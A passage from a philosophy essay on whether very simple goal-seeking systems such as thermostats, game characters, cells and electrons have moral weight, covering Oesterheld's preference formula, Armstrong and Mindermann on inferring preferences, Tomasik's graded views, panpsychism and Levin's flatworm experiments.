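| --- | --- | --- |
| Constant function: prior × likelihood | 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225 | 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225 |
| Goal: prior × likelihood | 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 |
| Overall probability | 0.295 | 0.235 |
| Posterior of the goal | 0.07 / 0.295 ≈ 0.24 | 0.01 / 0.235 ≈ 0.04 |

If u is 1 when X stays on and 0 when it does not, keeping X on adds 0.24 to the total for each A and 0.04 for each B, so about six Bs count as much as one A. A yes-or-no criterion would require deciding whether B is an agent. Oesterheld's formula instead puts most of B's probability on the constant function, so B's faint goal has little influence on the total.

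The result depends heavily on the prior. If the goal's prior were 0.01 instead of 0.1, its posterior for A would fall to about 0.03, even though A would be unchanged.

Oesterheld relies on constant functions to make stones and debris irrelevant, since a being that doesn't care what happens gives us no reason to prefer one history to another. This works if the same structures will exist whatever we do. If our choice affects which structures exist, it works only if the constant is zero. If the constant function assigned 5 to every history, for example, it would add about 3.8 to the welfare of an A and 4.8 to that of a B, so we would have a reason to replace As with Bs merely because Bs are more indifferent.

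The zero point matters for real goals too. We could score "keep X on" as 1 for success and 0 for failure, or as 0 for success and −1 for failure. Both scales describe the same preference. On the first, making more As in a world where X stays on improves that world. On the second, it adds no value, and making more As where X goes off does harm. The choice of scale therefore determines whether creating satisfied beings is good, which is one of the most disputed questions in population ethics.

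### Sums that nobody can calculate

No computer could evaluate the formula exactly, even for a small world, because the simplicity prior requires the length of the shortest program for each utility function, and no general method can find that length. The number of structures is also enormous. Applying the formula to our own world would require describing every particle and translating from cells into real physics.

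Oesterheld replies that he did not intend the formula as a decision procedure for humans. This is fair, since a theory can be right about what makes a history better even if nobody can do the calculations. But he admits that the difficulty also affects philosophical discussion. We normally test a moral theory by working out what it implies in particular cases, and if nobody can do this, a disastrous implication could go unnoticed.

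The total may not exist. If time never ends, the sum can grow without limit, and two histories can both have infinite value although one seems much better. Some infinite sums also change when their terms are added in a different order. Oesterheld therefore subtracts one history's terms from the other's before adding. If every step of one history is worth 2 and every step of the other is worth 1, the difference is positive at every step, so the first history is better.

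This remedy works in easy cases, but if the differences alternate between +1 and −1 forever, the running total never settles, and regrouping the terms can make either history look better. Oesterheld says that such histories may be incomparable or about equally good. Another problem is that the method compares the contents of the same cells at the same time, so if two infinite histories contain the same beings in slightly different places, it will compare each being with an unrelated patch of the other world.

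### Rational choice and mistakes

To calculate P(str@i | u), we must know what a rational chooser would do, and philosophers disagree about that. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor has put £1 million in a closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you also to take an open box containing £1,000. According to evidential decision theory, you should leave the £1,000, because people who leave it nearly always find the million, whereas according to causal decision theory, you should take both boxes, because your choice cannot change what is already in them. A structure that leaves the £1,000 therefore seems to value money highly if we assume evidential decision theory, but to have some other goal if we assume causal decision theory. Oesterheld acknowledges that the formula seems to need a solution to this debate.

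Real beings also make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed how serious this problem is. They describe a person by two things, a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns her wants into actions. The planner includes all her cleverness and all her biases. Together they produce her policy:

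p(R) = policy

Even the entire policy does not determine the reward function R, because for any reward function, some planner would turn it into exactly this behaviour. A woman who eats lunch every day may want food and be good at getting it, or she may want to starve and be extremely bad at it.

The obvious reply is that we should prefer the simpler explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward function. They find that several silly explanations are about as short as any explanation can be:

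- The person wants nothing, and her planner produces her policy whatever the reward function is.
- She wants to do exactly what she does in every situation, and plans perfectly.
- She wants to avoid doing exactly what she does, and her planner always picks the worst option.

Each of these requires little more than a description of the policy, which every correct explanation must produce anyway.

They also show that any sensible explanation has a reversed twin. If −p is a planner that treats every reward function as if it were its opposite, then

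−p(−R) = p(R)

The twin reverses both everything the person wants and her planning, so her behaviour stays the same. Its description is longer by only two minus signs. Simplicity therefore gives us little reason to think that she is pursuing her goals competently rather than pursuing the opposite goals with systematic incompetence.

These results assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could always invent a language in which their favourite explanation had the shortest description. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the explanation a sensible person would give is more complex than the silly ones. One of their reasons is that a complete account of a person's planning would have to include their biases, which are very detailed. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect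 seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

A critic could answer that people's behaviour comes from their goals and planning, so the shortest description of a policy may already contain both. The silly explanations would then be no shorter than the sensible one. This seems a reasonable doubt about the further claim, but it does not affect the reversed twin.

The critic could also point out that we can add two minus signs to theories in physics, and nobody thinks this is a problem for physics. When two physical theories make all the same predictions, it doesn't matter in practice which we use, but *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that it does matter which account of someone's preferences we use. Someone who wanted to help the woman at lunch would bring her food on one account and take it away on the other. Similarly, *preferences as an instinctive stance*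 notes that we take Dennett's stance to predict people, whereas here we want to know their preferences in order to satisfy them.

Oesterheld's formula avoids the reversed twin by assuming that the imaginary chooser is approximately rational. If we dropped this assumption and averaged over every possible planner, u and its opposite, −u, would often get similar weights. Most of a person's welfare could then cancel out, and the formula would imply that she hardly mattered.

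So the assumption of rationality is essential, but neither the physical facts nor a preference for simplicity can justify it. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative and think that people must share some, since we often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational. This doesn't refute Oesterheld, who says that his probabilities are partly subjective, but anyone who uses his formula to find preferences in a physical world has to decide first what counts as a mistake.

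The assumption also gives wrong results for beings whose mistakes follow a pattern. A chooser who makes occasional random errors is still roughly rational. But if a man misses a deadline every week because he underestimates how long his work will take, a formula that does not allow for this bias will make missing deadlines look like one of his goals. Harsanyi wanted to count "true" preferences, the ones people would have if they knew all the relevant facts and reasoned carefully. To find them, we must separate what the man wants from how he plans, and we cannot do this from his behaviour.

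Oesterheld's formula uses more information than behaviour alone, because a structure includes whatever is inside it. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example of how this could help. Alice has a very strong hand in a poker game against Bob, who has been betting confidently. She bets instead of folding. She may want his money and think, from the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm him by letting him win, and think, from his confidence, that he will. If we could read her decision procedure as a computer program, we might see which calculation she had made. However, we would have to trust that a variable labelled "chance of winning" really represented that chance, and brain cells have no labels.

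### Counting the same mind many times

The formula adds up all structures, including ones that overlap. A human brain with one neuron missing is a slightly different structure from the whole brain, but it would presumably serve almost the same goals. A brain has about 86 billion neurons, so it contains about 86 billion structures that each lack one neuron, and nearly 4 × 10²¹ that each lack two. There are even more structures that combine the brain with nearby objects that make no difference to its goals. The formula could therefore count one person's wish to live an astronomical number of times. It would also count an ant's wish many times, but far fewer, because an ant's brain has fewer parts. How much the person and the ant mattered would then depend largely on how many almost identical structures each contained.

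We could count only one structure in each overlapping group, such as the one with the best-supported goal. But this is like the rule that gave integrated information theory its strange result about people at a workshop. With the ants, we would have to ignore either the colony or its members. We could instead count each goal once, however many structures have it, but then a million people who wanted the same outcome might count for no more than one person.

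In *Fuzzy, Nested Minds Problematize Utilitarian Aggregation*, Tomasik (2015) argues that this is a problem for utilitarianism generally, because minds blur into each other and large ones can contain smaller ones. He considers several changes to how utilitarians add up welfare and finds none of them promising. For now, he picks out the most noticeable systems at each level of organisation, an approach he calls "kludgey". It would count both ants and colonies but leave out most of the near-copies. It also brings back human judgement about what counts as a being, which Oesterheld hoped to avoid.

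### Comparing one being's goals with another's

Doubling all the numbers in a utility function doesn't change the preferences it represents, but it doubles the function's influence in a sum. Harsanyi uses the similarity postulate to set the scale. Oesterheld has no equivalent for structures, and says that his formula makes the problem more explicit but does not solve it.

The simplicity prior could make this worse. Multiplying a utility function by 10¹⁰⁰ takes only a few extra symbols, so it lowers the function's prior only moderately. Utility functions with enormous values would therefore dominate the sum, which could easily be infinite.

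Oesterheld mentions requiring all utility functions to stay between 0 and 1 as a remedy. This prevents infinite values, but it is also a moral decision. If each function goes from 0 for its worst history to 1 for its best, structure A's goal of keeping a cell on has the same range as a person's desire to see her children grow up. The only remaining difference is each goal's posterior weight, which depends on how well the goal explains the structure, not on how much is at stake for the being that has it.

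*Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* raises a related question about Harsanyi's own result, that moral value follows the total of certain numbers. If those numbers aren't connected with well-being, the theorem might not support utilitarianism at all. Oesterheld derives his numbers by explaining physical structures, which makes the connection harder to see.

### Empty patches with goals

Oesterheld worries that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the comparison of histories, and says this is hard to check because nobody can compute the formula. A rough calculation suggests that his worry is justified.

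A ten-by-ten patch of cells in the Game of Life can be filled in 2¹⁰⁰ ways. Suppose all the cells are dead. An indifferent chooser, equally likely to pick any pattern, would pick this one with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, while a chooser who wants the cells to be dead would almost certainly pick it. If this goal takes 30 more bits to describe than indifference does, its prior is 2³⁰ times smaller, but it is still the better explanation by about 2⁷⁰ to 1. An empty patch therefore has an overwhelmingly well-supported goal of being empty, which is already satisfied. In a mostly empty grid, such patches would vastly outnumber anything that resembled an animal.

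The simplicity prior does exclude such goals for a random pattern. Describing the pattern takes about another 100 bits, so indifference is more probable by around 2³⁰ to 1. This is what Oesterheld meant when he said the prior would exclude goals made to fit the structure in question, but it does not exclude them when the structure is simple.

Oesterheld leaves the probabilities open, so we could change how the indifferent chooser behaves. If it also favoured patterns with short descriptions, it would often pick the empty patch, and the goal would lose its advantage. But the shortest description of a human brain might well mention the person's goals. The indifferent chooser would then favour that brain too, and the person's goals would have little or no advantage over indifference. Orseau and colleagues had the same problem with devices that could simulate agents. To avoid both results, we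 would need an indifferent chooser that favoured empty patches but not brains, and it is not obvious how to define one without already knowing which structures have goals.

The blogger niplav (2023) similarly objects that if we read preferences from behaviour alone, any system in equilibrium would seem to have got what it wanted. He also imagines a preference for as many physical copies of itself as possible to exist. If a theory counts each new copy, it could imply that we should fill the universe with them.

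### Counting beliefs instead of outcomes

Oesterheld's preference formula makes a person's welfare depend on events that she may never hear about. If she wants her novel to survive and the last copy burns after her death, her welfare is lower than it would have been. Many utilitarians think that only what a person experiences can make her life better or worse. The 2018 account of well-being as believed preference satisfaction by Oesterheld, a preprint that had not gone through peer review, suits a version of this view. It changes one term of the formula:

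H(a@i) = Σᵤ P(u | a@i) × E[u(h) | a]

Here a is the agent, and the weights are the same as before. But E[u(h) | a] replaces u(h), the actual value of the history. It is the value we would expect if all we knew about the world was a's physical make-up, which includes a's memories. Oesterheld's example is Anna, whose main aim in life is to protect the environment. She has read books, studied statistics and visited the Arctic, and her brain contains traces of all this. If those traces suggest that the environment is in a bad state, she is unhappy according to the formula, even if the environment is actually recovering.

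The earlier illustration shows how the two formulas can differ. Suppose that structures like A usually occur in histories where cell X stays on, so that, given A's make-up, we would expect X to stay on with probability 0.9. In the actual history, X goes off. A's goal then contributes 0 to its welfare under the preference formula, but 0.24 × 0.9, or about 0.22, under the hedonistic formula.

We now need another prior, which gives the probability of each history before we look at the agent. A more basic problem, which Oesterheld recognised, is that a body contains far more information than its owner can use. A doctor might be able to tell from a man's blood that he will live to a hundred, but the man does not believe it and gets no happiness from it.

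People also draw the wrong conclusions from information they do have. Oesterheld describes Bob, who knows accident statistics for his region that imply a 0.01 per cent chance of his dying in a car crash next year. Bob thinks he is a better driver than most and puts the chance at 0.0001 per cent. The formula uses the first figure, so it rates Bob as less happy than he is. Assuming rationality is therefore even riskier for beliefs than for goals. Oesterheld suggests looking at the computation a brain performs instead of its complete physical state, but notes that it is hard to tell which computation a physical system is performing.

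Another problem is that the formula gives old and new beliefs the same weight. Winning the lottery makes people very happy for a while, but knowing for years that they are rich adds much less. One solution is to measure changes in belief, but then we have to decide which earlier structure was the same person, and the formula doesn't define personal identity. Another is to give more weight to whatever the agent is currently thinking about, which would again require us to interpret its computations.

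Even with these repairs, the formula would not require an agent to feel anything. A thermostat's sensor carries information about whether the room is at the right temperature, so the formula assigns the thermostat a small amount of happiness when the room is warm enough.

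## How much very simple goal-seeking systems would count

Anyone who thinks a thermostat has a small amount of happiness has to decide how small. Brian Tomasik, whose essays gave Oesterheld his starting point, has tried to answer this for systems much simpler than animals. He thinks no sharp line separates the systems that matter from the rest, and that many features, including goal-directed behaviour, each add a little to how much a system matters.

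### Squirrels, hammers and thermostats

In *Do Video-Game Characters Matter Morally?*, Tomasik discusses Squirrel Eat Squirrel, a game with only 396 lines of code. Its squirrels wander across the screen and sometimes change direction at random. The player's squirrel eats the smaller ones, and the larger ones injure it. Since the wandering squirrels do not look for food or avoid danger, we can predict them in much the same way as asteroids drifting near a planet. The Hammer Bros. in Super Mario Bros., by contrast, turn to face Mario and chase him if he waits long enough. We can predict this by assuming that they want to hit him and know where he is, which is what Dennett calls taking the intentional stance. On Tomasik's view, a Hammer Bro therefore counts for slightly more than a squirrel.

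Some game characters have explicit goals. In the game F.E.A.R., a soldier, an assassin and a rat can all have the goals of patrolling and killing the enemy. The rat has no means of attack, so it never finds a plan for killing anyone and patrols instead. Its goal of killing may still be important even though it is so far out of reach, since, as Tomasik points out, a person can desperately want to see someone who has died.

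Tomasik gives most weight to learning from reward and punishment, representing some states as better than others, and spreading that information through the system. He thinks goal-directed behaviour and complex responses to the surroundings plausibly add a little more. Appearance adds almost nothing, because a programmer can make a character scream without giving it any process that resembles pain. He compares human sentience to a boulder and says the sentience of present-day game characters might be a grain of sand.

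Tomasik accepts that the same reasoning covers search engines and companies, since we can also predict their behaviour from their goals. The philosopher John Searle argued that this kind of reasoning leads to an absurd result. If we do not distinguish real goals from apparent ones, everything has goals, and a falling stone wants to reach the centre of the Earth. Tomasik agrees that this follows but does not find it absurd. He sees goals as a way of describing mechanical systems that fits some better than others.

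*Flavors of Computation Are Flavors of Consciousness* (Tomasik, 2014) treats consciousness similarly, proposing that we call a process conscious to the degree that we feel moral concern about it. This makes it hard to justify the concern by appealing to consciousness. If "slightly conscious" means that we care about a thermostat slightly, we cannot give its slight consciousness as our reason for caring. Tomasik can still point out similarities between thermostats and animals and hope that we respond to them. But if someone sees the similarities and feels no concern, Tomasik cannot say that they have overlooked a fact.

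### The most a thermostat could count

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism* (2006), Tomasik says he would give a thermostat's preference an extremely tiny weight. Opening the windows on a cold day might thwart a thermostat set to 22.5 degrees, but he thinks it is probably better to thwart ten million thermostats than to leave one mouse shivering in the cold for 30 seconds.

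We can turn this into a ceiling. Let t be how bad it is to thwart one thermostat, and m how bad the mouse's 30 seconds are. Then

10,000,000 × t < m, so t < m / 10,000,000

Thwarting a thermostat is therefore less than one ten-millionth as bad as the mouse's half-minute. This is an upper limit, and the true figure could be far lower or even zero. The comparison per second depends on how long the thermostats go without the right temperature, which Tomasik does not specify. If it is 30 seconds, a thermostat counts for less than one ten-millionth as much as the mouse per second. If it is an hour, that limit is 120 times lower.

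Even with such a low upper limit, thermostats could matter in large numbers. A cold snap that kept a billion of them from reaching their set temperatures could be almost as bad as 100 mice shivering for 30 seconds.

Tomasik thinks a digital thermostat plausibly counts for more than a bond between two atoms, partly because it has a small computer, a display and buttons. The computer might be relevant, but the display and buttons are there for the householder, and it is hard to see why they would give the thermostat more of a stake in the temperature.

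Tomasik gives a game character's suffering little weight because the character is so simple, not because he thinks the suffering is mild. He thinks the character would give up almost anything to avoid being killed, if it could make such trades, so he regards its suffering as extreme by its own standards.

The order in which we apply the weight and the cut-off matters to people who think that trivial pains do not add up. Suppose that pains below 10 on a scale from 0 to 100 count for nothing, and that a character with a weight of one-millionth has a pain of 90. If we apply the cut-off first, the pain passes it and the character contributes 0.00009 to the total. If we apply the weight first, the result falls below the cut-off, and even a billion such characters would contribute nothing. Tomasik prefers to apply the cut-off first. Otherwise, he argues, a being whose mind was vastly richer than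 ours could treat human torture as a pinprick, and perhaps no number of tortured humans could outweigh five seconds of its agony.

### When tiny weights add up

Tiny moral weights become a problem when enough things have them. The table uses Tomasik's rough figures for the number of each kind of thing. The last column gives the weight of each member, as a fraction of a human's, at which the kind's total weight would equal that of all humans.

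| Kind of thing | Number | Weight needed to equal all humans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Humans | 10¹⁰ | 1 |
| Insects | 10¹⁹ | 10⁻⁹ |
| Bacteria | 10³⁰ | 10⁻²⁰ |
| Hydrogen atoms in the observable universe | 10⁸⁰ | 10⁻⁷⁰ |

Including animals makes little difference to the atoms' advantage. Even if every insect counted as much as a human, the atoms would outweigh all humans and insects together as long as each atom had more than about 10⁻⁶¹ of a human's moral weight.

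Two electrons move apart when they are close, and Brian Tomasik suggests that it may be easier to predict this by saying that they want to avoid each other than by using the equations of physics. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Brian Tomasik* (2016), notes from a discussion with the researcher Luke Muehlhauser, he gives an electron a very small moral weight, though he has no numerical estimate. He says one electron would never affect a practical decision, but the roughly 10⁸⁰ in the universe might matter together.

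A utilitarian could reply that only differences between outcomes matter. If electrons will repel each other just as often whatever we do, their welfare gives us no reason to choose one action over another, however large the total. We also have no idea whether repulsion is good or bad for an electron. Tomasik answers that with further thought we might find a reason to prefer some physical processes to others, and that a much more advanced civilisation might be able to change which ones occur. With numbers this large, even a tiny chance of success could outweigh everything we might do for animals. The reply therefore works only for someone who can rule out that chance or has a reason to ignore it.

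### Cells, companies and states

Counting becomes even harder when one goal-seeking system contains another. For example, a cell keeps its salt concentration steady inside a person who works for a company trying to make a profit. Tomasik discusses a standard thought experiment in which the people of China use telephones to reproduce the workings of a single brain. If the whole has a mind, the citizens still have theirs, so we might count one more being. We might then have to count the same population without one citizen as a further being. Such near-copies are also a problem for Oesterheld's formula. Similarly, if a country can have welfare, perhaps each state and city can too, and a merger between two companies might reduce the number of beings.

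Sometimes it doesn't matter which level we count. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay compares a decision to an election among parts of the brain. If 45 per cent of the votes are for going to sleep and 55 per cent are for staying up to answer a comment, adding up the votes gives a margin of 10 points for staying up. We could instead count only the person's resulting preference, which is weak because the election was close, and so also worth 10. But if we count both, we get 20, and a being whose brain had more levels of organisation would count for more even if it wanted the same things just as strongly.

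When the levels disagree, the choice does matter. The people on the telephones may be exhausted while the brain they reproduce is content. Tomasik considers several rules for what to count, and each has a serious cost:

| What we count | Cost |
| --- | --- |
| Only the smallest systems | Ignores anything that belongs only to the whole |
| Only the largest system | Includes a country but leaves out its citizens |
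| Every connected system | Treats a body plus some nearby air as another being |
| The smallest system that carries out a process such as fear | Needs a complete list of the processes that matter |
| A total for the world, without individuals | Nobody knows how to assess welfare without asking whose it is |

Looking for the smallest system that carries out a process seems the most promising, because it excludes the nearby air. But there may be more than one smallest system. If fear required any 900 neurons out of a group of 1,000, more than 10¹³⁹ sets of 900 would each be enough.

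### Thresholds, steep curves and compromises

The simplest way to prevent swamping is to require a minimum level of thought, feeling or memory before a system's preferences count at all. Systems below the minimum would then add nothing to the total, even if there were 10⁸⁰ of them. But a minimum is a yes-or-no criterion, so we again need a physical definition of the required property and a reason for drawing the line where we do.

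The minimum level of complexity would matter less if moral weight rose gradually from zero at that point. If x is a system's complexity and c is the minimum, its weight could be x − c above the minimum and zero below it. A system just above the minimum would then count for barely more than one just below it. We would still have to choose c, and a large enough number of systems slightly above it could outweigh everyone else.

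Tomasik prefers a curve without a break. In his 2014 essay, he argues that our valuations should not jump, because the underlying physics has no jumps, but that they "can be very steep". He mentions the number of neurons, or its square root, as a rough guide to how insects compare with humans. We can test how much depends on this choice by setting a being's weight at

w = (n / 86 billion)ᵏ

where n is its number of neurons, 86 billion is the human number, and k determines how steep the curve is. Suppose that all 10¹⁹ insects had a million neurons each, about as many as a bee.

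| k | One insect compared with a human | All insects, in human equivalents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ½ | 1/293 | 3 × 10¹⁶ |
| 1 | 1/86,000 | 10¹⁴ |
| 2 | 1/7.4 billion | 1.4 billion |

If we weight each animal by its neuron count or the square root of that count, insects outweigh ten billion humans by a factor of thousands or millions. If we square the count, humans outweigh insects. We can't work out the right value of k from facts about neurons, and squaring has consequences that few people would accept. A mouse, with about 71 million neurons, would count for less than a millionth of a human, while an African elephant, with about 257 billion, would count for nearly nine humans. Most of the elephant's neurons are in its cerebellum, and we might want to leave those out, but then we would need a theory of which neurons matter.

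Another response is to stop any single theory from deciding everything. Open Philanthropy reports that Tomasik dislikes the idea that suffering in physics could dominate his moral concerns. He therefore uses something like Nick Bostrom's "parliamentary method", in which delegates for each moral theory, allotted in proportion to its plausibility, negotiate with one another. He once suggested spending 10 per cent of his resources on higher animals, 25 per cent on insects and similar creatures, 40 per cent on digital minds in the far future, and 25 per cent on the most speculative possibilities, including physics.

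Dividing time this way is sensible for someone with conflicting beliefs. But nearly all the work on animals is a mistake if atoms dominate, and the work on physics is a mistake if atoms count for nothing. The shares of time also come from intuition, so we cannot use them to work out how much a thermostat counts.

### Whether an electron is slightly a table

The problem comes from assuming that everything has at least some weight, and Muehlhauser rejects that assumption. According to Open Philanthropy, he and Tomasik agree that consciousness probably has no sharp boundary and varies along many dimensions. But Muehlhauser thinks certain features must interact in the right way before a system has any consciousness, while Tomasik thinks each feature contributes something on its own.

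As a simplified example, suppose we score a system from 0 to 1 on learning from reward (L), monitoring itself (M) and sharing information among its parts (S). Its consciousness might be (L + M + S) / 3 on an additive view, or L × M × S on a view that requires all three to work together. A program that scores 0.6 for learning and 0 for the rest then gets 0.2 on the additive view and 0 on the other. Neither man proposed these formulas, but they show why the number of such programs matters to Tomasik and need not matter to Muehlhauser.

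Tomasik gives everything some weight because he thinks concepts fit things to different degrees. The fit decreases as a thing becomes less like a typical example, but it never reaches zero. For example, a human might fit the concept "conscious" 99 per cent and an electron 0.01 per cent. If moral weight were proportional to these numbers, the roughly 10²⁶ electrons in a glass of water would outweigh all of humanity by a factor of about a trillion. Tomasik does not use the numbers this way, but to avoid that result, weight would have to fall much more steeply than fit does.

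Muehlhauser objects that we don't treat other concepts this way. Someone who likes contemporary brutalist architecture in Ukraine has no reason to be slightly fond of sea slugs, and an electron is not even slightly furniture. Tomasik agrees about everyday speech but thinks the question changes for someone who wants to maximise something. A being that wanted to maximise the number of tables would need a rule for what counts as a table, and if electrons counted even slightly, enough of them would outweigh one table.

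Muehlhauser seems to be right about this. A trillion loose electrons are not even a small part of a table. Tomasik's example shows what would follow if electrons counted slightly, but it gives no reason to think that they do.

The disagreement is partly about how quickly moral weight falls as things become less like a typical conscious being. Let d be a thing's distance from such a being, in some unit. If its weight is 1 / (1 + d), the weight falls to 10⁻⁸⁰ only at a distance of about 10⁸⁰. If its weight is e⁻ᵈ, it falls that far at a distance of about 184. If its weight is 1 − d/10 until it reaches zero, everything more than 10 units away has no weight. The concept of consciousness does not determine which formula to use, so its vagueness does not imply that electrons matter.

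Muehlhauser has a problem too, because he has to say which features must interact, and how. He would not care about a giant table that listed what a person would do in every situation, even if it reproduced the person's behaviour. But he says he would need to understand how insect brains work before deciding whether to care about insects. In practice, he and Tomasik might agree about most cases if Tomasik's weights fell steeply enough and Tomasik rounded the smallest to zero.

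### Reasons for and against suffering in particles

Magnus Vinding, in *Reasons to doubt that suffering is ontologically prevalent*, questions whether simple systems suffer at all. He points out that people with certain rare genetic conditions seem never to feel pain or suffering. Their brains are full of particles, cells and electrical signals, so none of these can be enough to produce suffering.

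This is good evidence that a person does not feel the suffering of her particles, but weak evidence that the particles do not suffer. A company can do well while its employees are miserable. Vinding considers the possibility of hidden suffering in the brain, and replies that even the processes these people are aware of involve countless particles. But on Tomasik's view, a whole and its parts can have separate experiences, so we can infer little about the parts from a painless experience of the whole.

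Vinding's other argument is stronger. Biologists have linked suffering in animals to particular genes and complicated brain structures. If suffering were a general feature of matter, we would expect a much wider range of structures to produce it. He compares suffering to the desire to go to a Taylor Swift concert and share the event with one's Instagram followers. Nobody thinks an electron might have this desire, because we know how much mental machinery it requires. Suffering is less specific, as he admits, but it may require more machinery than we notice.

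Vinding doesn't rule out suffering in electrons, so someone might multiply the tiny probability that they suffer by their enormous number and conclude that they should dominate our decisions. The product may be as large as Tomasik's sum of tiny degrees, but it means something different. Electrons are all alike, so presumably either all of them suffer or none do, and by far the most likely result of trying to help them is that nobody benefits. Vinding adds that we would have to consider other remote possibilities too, such as that concern for electrons might distract people from animals, or make those who want to reduce suffering look absurd, and so increase extreme suffering overall.

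Tomasik also mentions the view that no amount of mild discomfort can be worse than a single case of extreme suffering. This would prevent swamping only if the suffering of simple systems is mild, and he thinks it can be extreme by their own standards. He also describes an argument against such views. One prick with a 3 mm pin seems less bad than thousands with a 2 mm pin, and one with a 4 mm pin less bad than thousands with a 3 mm pin. If this pattern continues, an enormous number of pinpricks is worse than being stabbed with a sword, so someone who rejects that conclusion has to say where the pattern fails.

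There is also an argument for the moral standing of electrons that does not depend on goals. According to Russellian panpsychism, physics describes what properties such as mass and charge do but not what they are in themselves, and at least some of them are forms of experience. Gottlieb and Fischer (2024), in *The Ethical Implications of Panpsychism*, argue roughly as follows:

1. If this theory is true, electrons are conscious.
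2. Any being whose life can go better or worse for it has moral standing.
3. Perhaps every conscious being has a life of this kind. If so, electrons have standing.
4. Perhaps only beings with pleasant or unpleasant experiences do. But panpsychists want to explain our experiences fully in terms of those of particles, and it is hard to see how they could explain the pain of a broken leg unless the particles' experiences were already pleasant or unpleasant.
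5. So, if the theory is true, electrons plausibly have moral standing.

The fourth step is persuasive against panpsychists who think that consciousness could never arise from matter that lacks it. If they say that unpleasantness arises from experiences that are not unpleasant at all, they need to explain why that is easier than getting consciousness from matter that lacks it. Someone who rejects panpsychism can ignore the argument. Tomasik calls his own view a kind of panpsychism, but he rejects hidden inner natures, so he cannot use the argument.

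Gottlieb and Fischer add that if electrons have standing, it is hard to avoid concluding that each one matters to a non-trivial degree. That would make swamping far worse than it is with Tomasik's tiny weights. But they doubt that panpsychism has practical consequences, because even if electrons have good and bad experiences, nobody knows which events cause them.

### Two-headed worms

Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, arrived at a graded view by studying how bodies grow and repair themselves. In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022), he argues that no sharp line separates true cognition from "just physics". Minds evolved gradually, and engineers could build something intermediate between any two kinds of system by combining living and artificial parts.

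Levin arranges systems by how we can most efficiently change what they do. To change a mechanical clock, we have to alter its parts. We can reset a thermostat's target temperature without knowing how the thermostat reaches it, and we can train a dog with rewards. With a person, a good argument may be enough. Finding a system's place on this scale requires experiments. Levin thinks it is a mistake to attribute hopes and dreams to a thermostat, because this does not help us predict or control it.

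Levin also compares systems by how far the largest goals they can pursue extend in space and time, which he calls the "cognitive light cone". A bacterium pursues sugar a tiny distance away over the next few moments. A dog can care about what happens near its home today, but not about events in the next town next month. A person can work for peace in a century she will not live to see. When cells join, they can pursue larger goals than any of them could alone, such as rebuilding a missing limb.

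Some of Levin's best-known experiments used planarians, flatworms that can regrow a whole body from a fragment. His laboratory cut pieces from the middle of worms and briefly exposed them to a chemical that blocks the channels through which neighbouring cells exchange electrical signals. Some pieces grew a head at each end. When the researchers later recut these worms in plain water, the pieces grew two heads again, although nobody had changed their genes. Levin interprets this to mean that the cells store a target shape and that the treatment altered it, much as someone might reset a thermostat.

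In 2013, Tal Shomrat and Levin trained planarians to feed in a brightly lit area and then cut off their heads. After the worms regrew their heads and received a short reminder, they fed there sooner than worms without the earlier training. Levin's group also found that tadpoles with badly misplaced facial organs often developed fairly normal faces, because the organs moved along unusual paths.

These experiments are good evidence that groups of cells can reach the same outcome by different routes, which is one mark of goal-directed behaviour, and that a brief intervention can permanently change the outcome. They do not show that the tissue feels anything or has a point of view. A sceptic could say that the cells of the two-headed worms form a network with two stable states, and that the chemical pushed the network from one to the other.

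Levin regards sentience as fundamentally tied to goal-directed activity, though he says that outside observers can study only some aspects of it. He also argues that what a being is made of, and whether it evolved or was built, are poor guides to how we should treat it. That is reasonable, but it leaves open what should guide us instead. If moral weight depended on the size of a being's goals, a company with thirty-year plans for five continents would count for far more than a baby whose goals extend no further than the next feed. If it depended on how well a being responds to argument, a patient under anaesthetic would count for less than a dog that is awake. To get from Levin's results to moral concern, we need the further premise that pursuing a goal makes a being matter for its own sake, which experiments on flatworms cannot establish.

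## Whether goals without feeling can ground moral standing

Several philosophers have defended the premise that experiments on flatworms cannot establish, that having goals can make a being matter for its own sake. They usually argue by way of welfare:

1. A being has moral standing if its life can go well or badly for it.
2. It is good for a being when its aims succeed, and bad for it when something thwarts them.
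3. A being can have aims without feeling anything.
4. So some beings that feel nothing have moral standing.

Most sentientists accept the first premise, so the dispute is mainly about the other two. The argument could succeed for unfeeling beings that have experiences, but never pleasant or unpleasant ones, and fail for those that have no experiences at all.

### Harm as a thwarted aim

In *Sympathy and Subjectivity* (1999), the philosopher Peter Carruthers imagined a man called Phenumb, who wants things and plans how to get them but feels no pleasure when he succeeds or distress when he fails. If Phenumb spends ten years building a boat and it sinks on its first day, we can still feel sorry for him, because he has lost something he wanted. Carruthers concluded that the most basic kind of mental harm is a thwarted desire rather than a bad feeling. Animals could therefore be proper objects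 of sympathy even if they had no conscious experiences.

We can sympathise with an animal without having obligations to it. In a 2007 essay that Godfrey-Smith quotes, Carruthers granted that invertebrates want things, make simple plans and can have their desires frustrated. He still thought they make no direct claims on us, and called the opposite belief "a serious moral perversion".

In *How to Count Animals, More or Less* (2019), Shelly Kagan imagines robots that have evolved on another planet and have families, art and politics, but no experiences. A scientist from Earth catches a young one and is about to cut it open when its mother runs up and begs him to stop. Kagan thinks it would be wrong for him to continue. The example is powerful, but it is hard to picture a mother begging without picturing her distress, which the robots are supposed to lack.

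Delon (2023), in *Agential value*, generalises Kagan's suggestion into the thesis that agency is enough for moral standing, whether or not the agent feels anything. He thinks events can be good or bad for a being by promoting or hindering its aims, or by involving the exercise of agency itself, as planning, exploring and playing do. He does not think being alive is enough, so he has to say that a plant growing towards the light is not exercising agency in the relevant sense.

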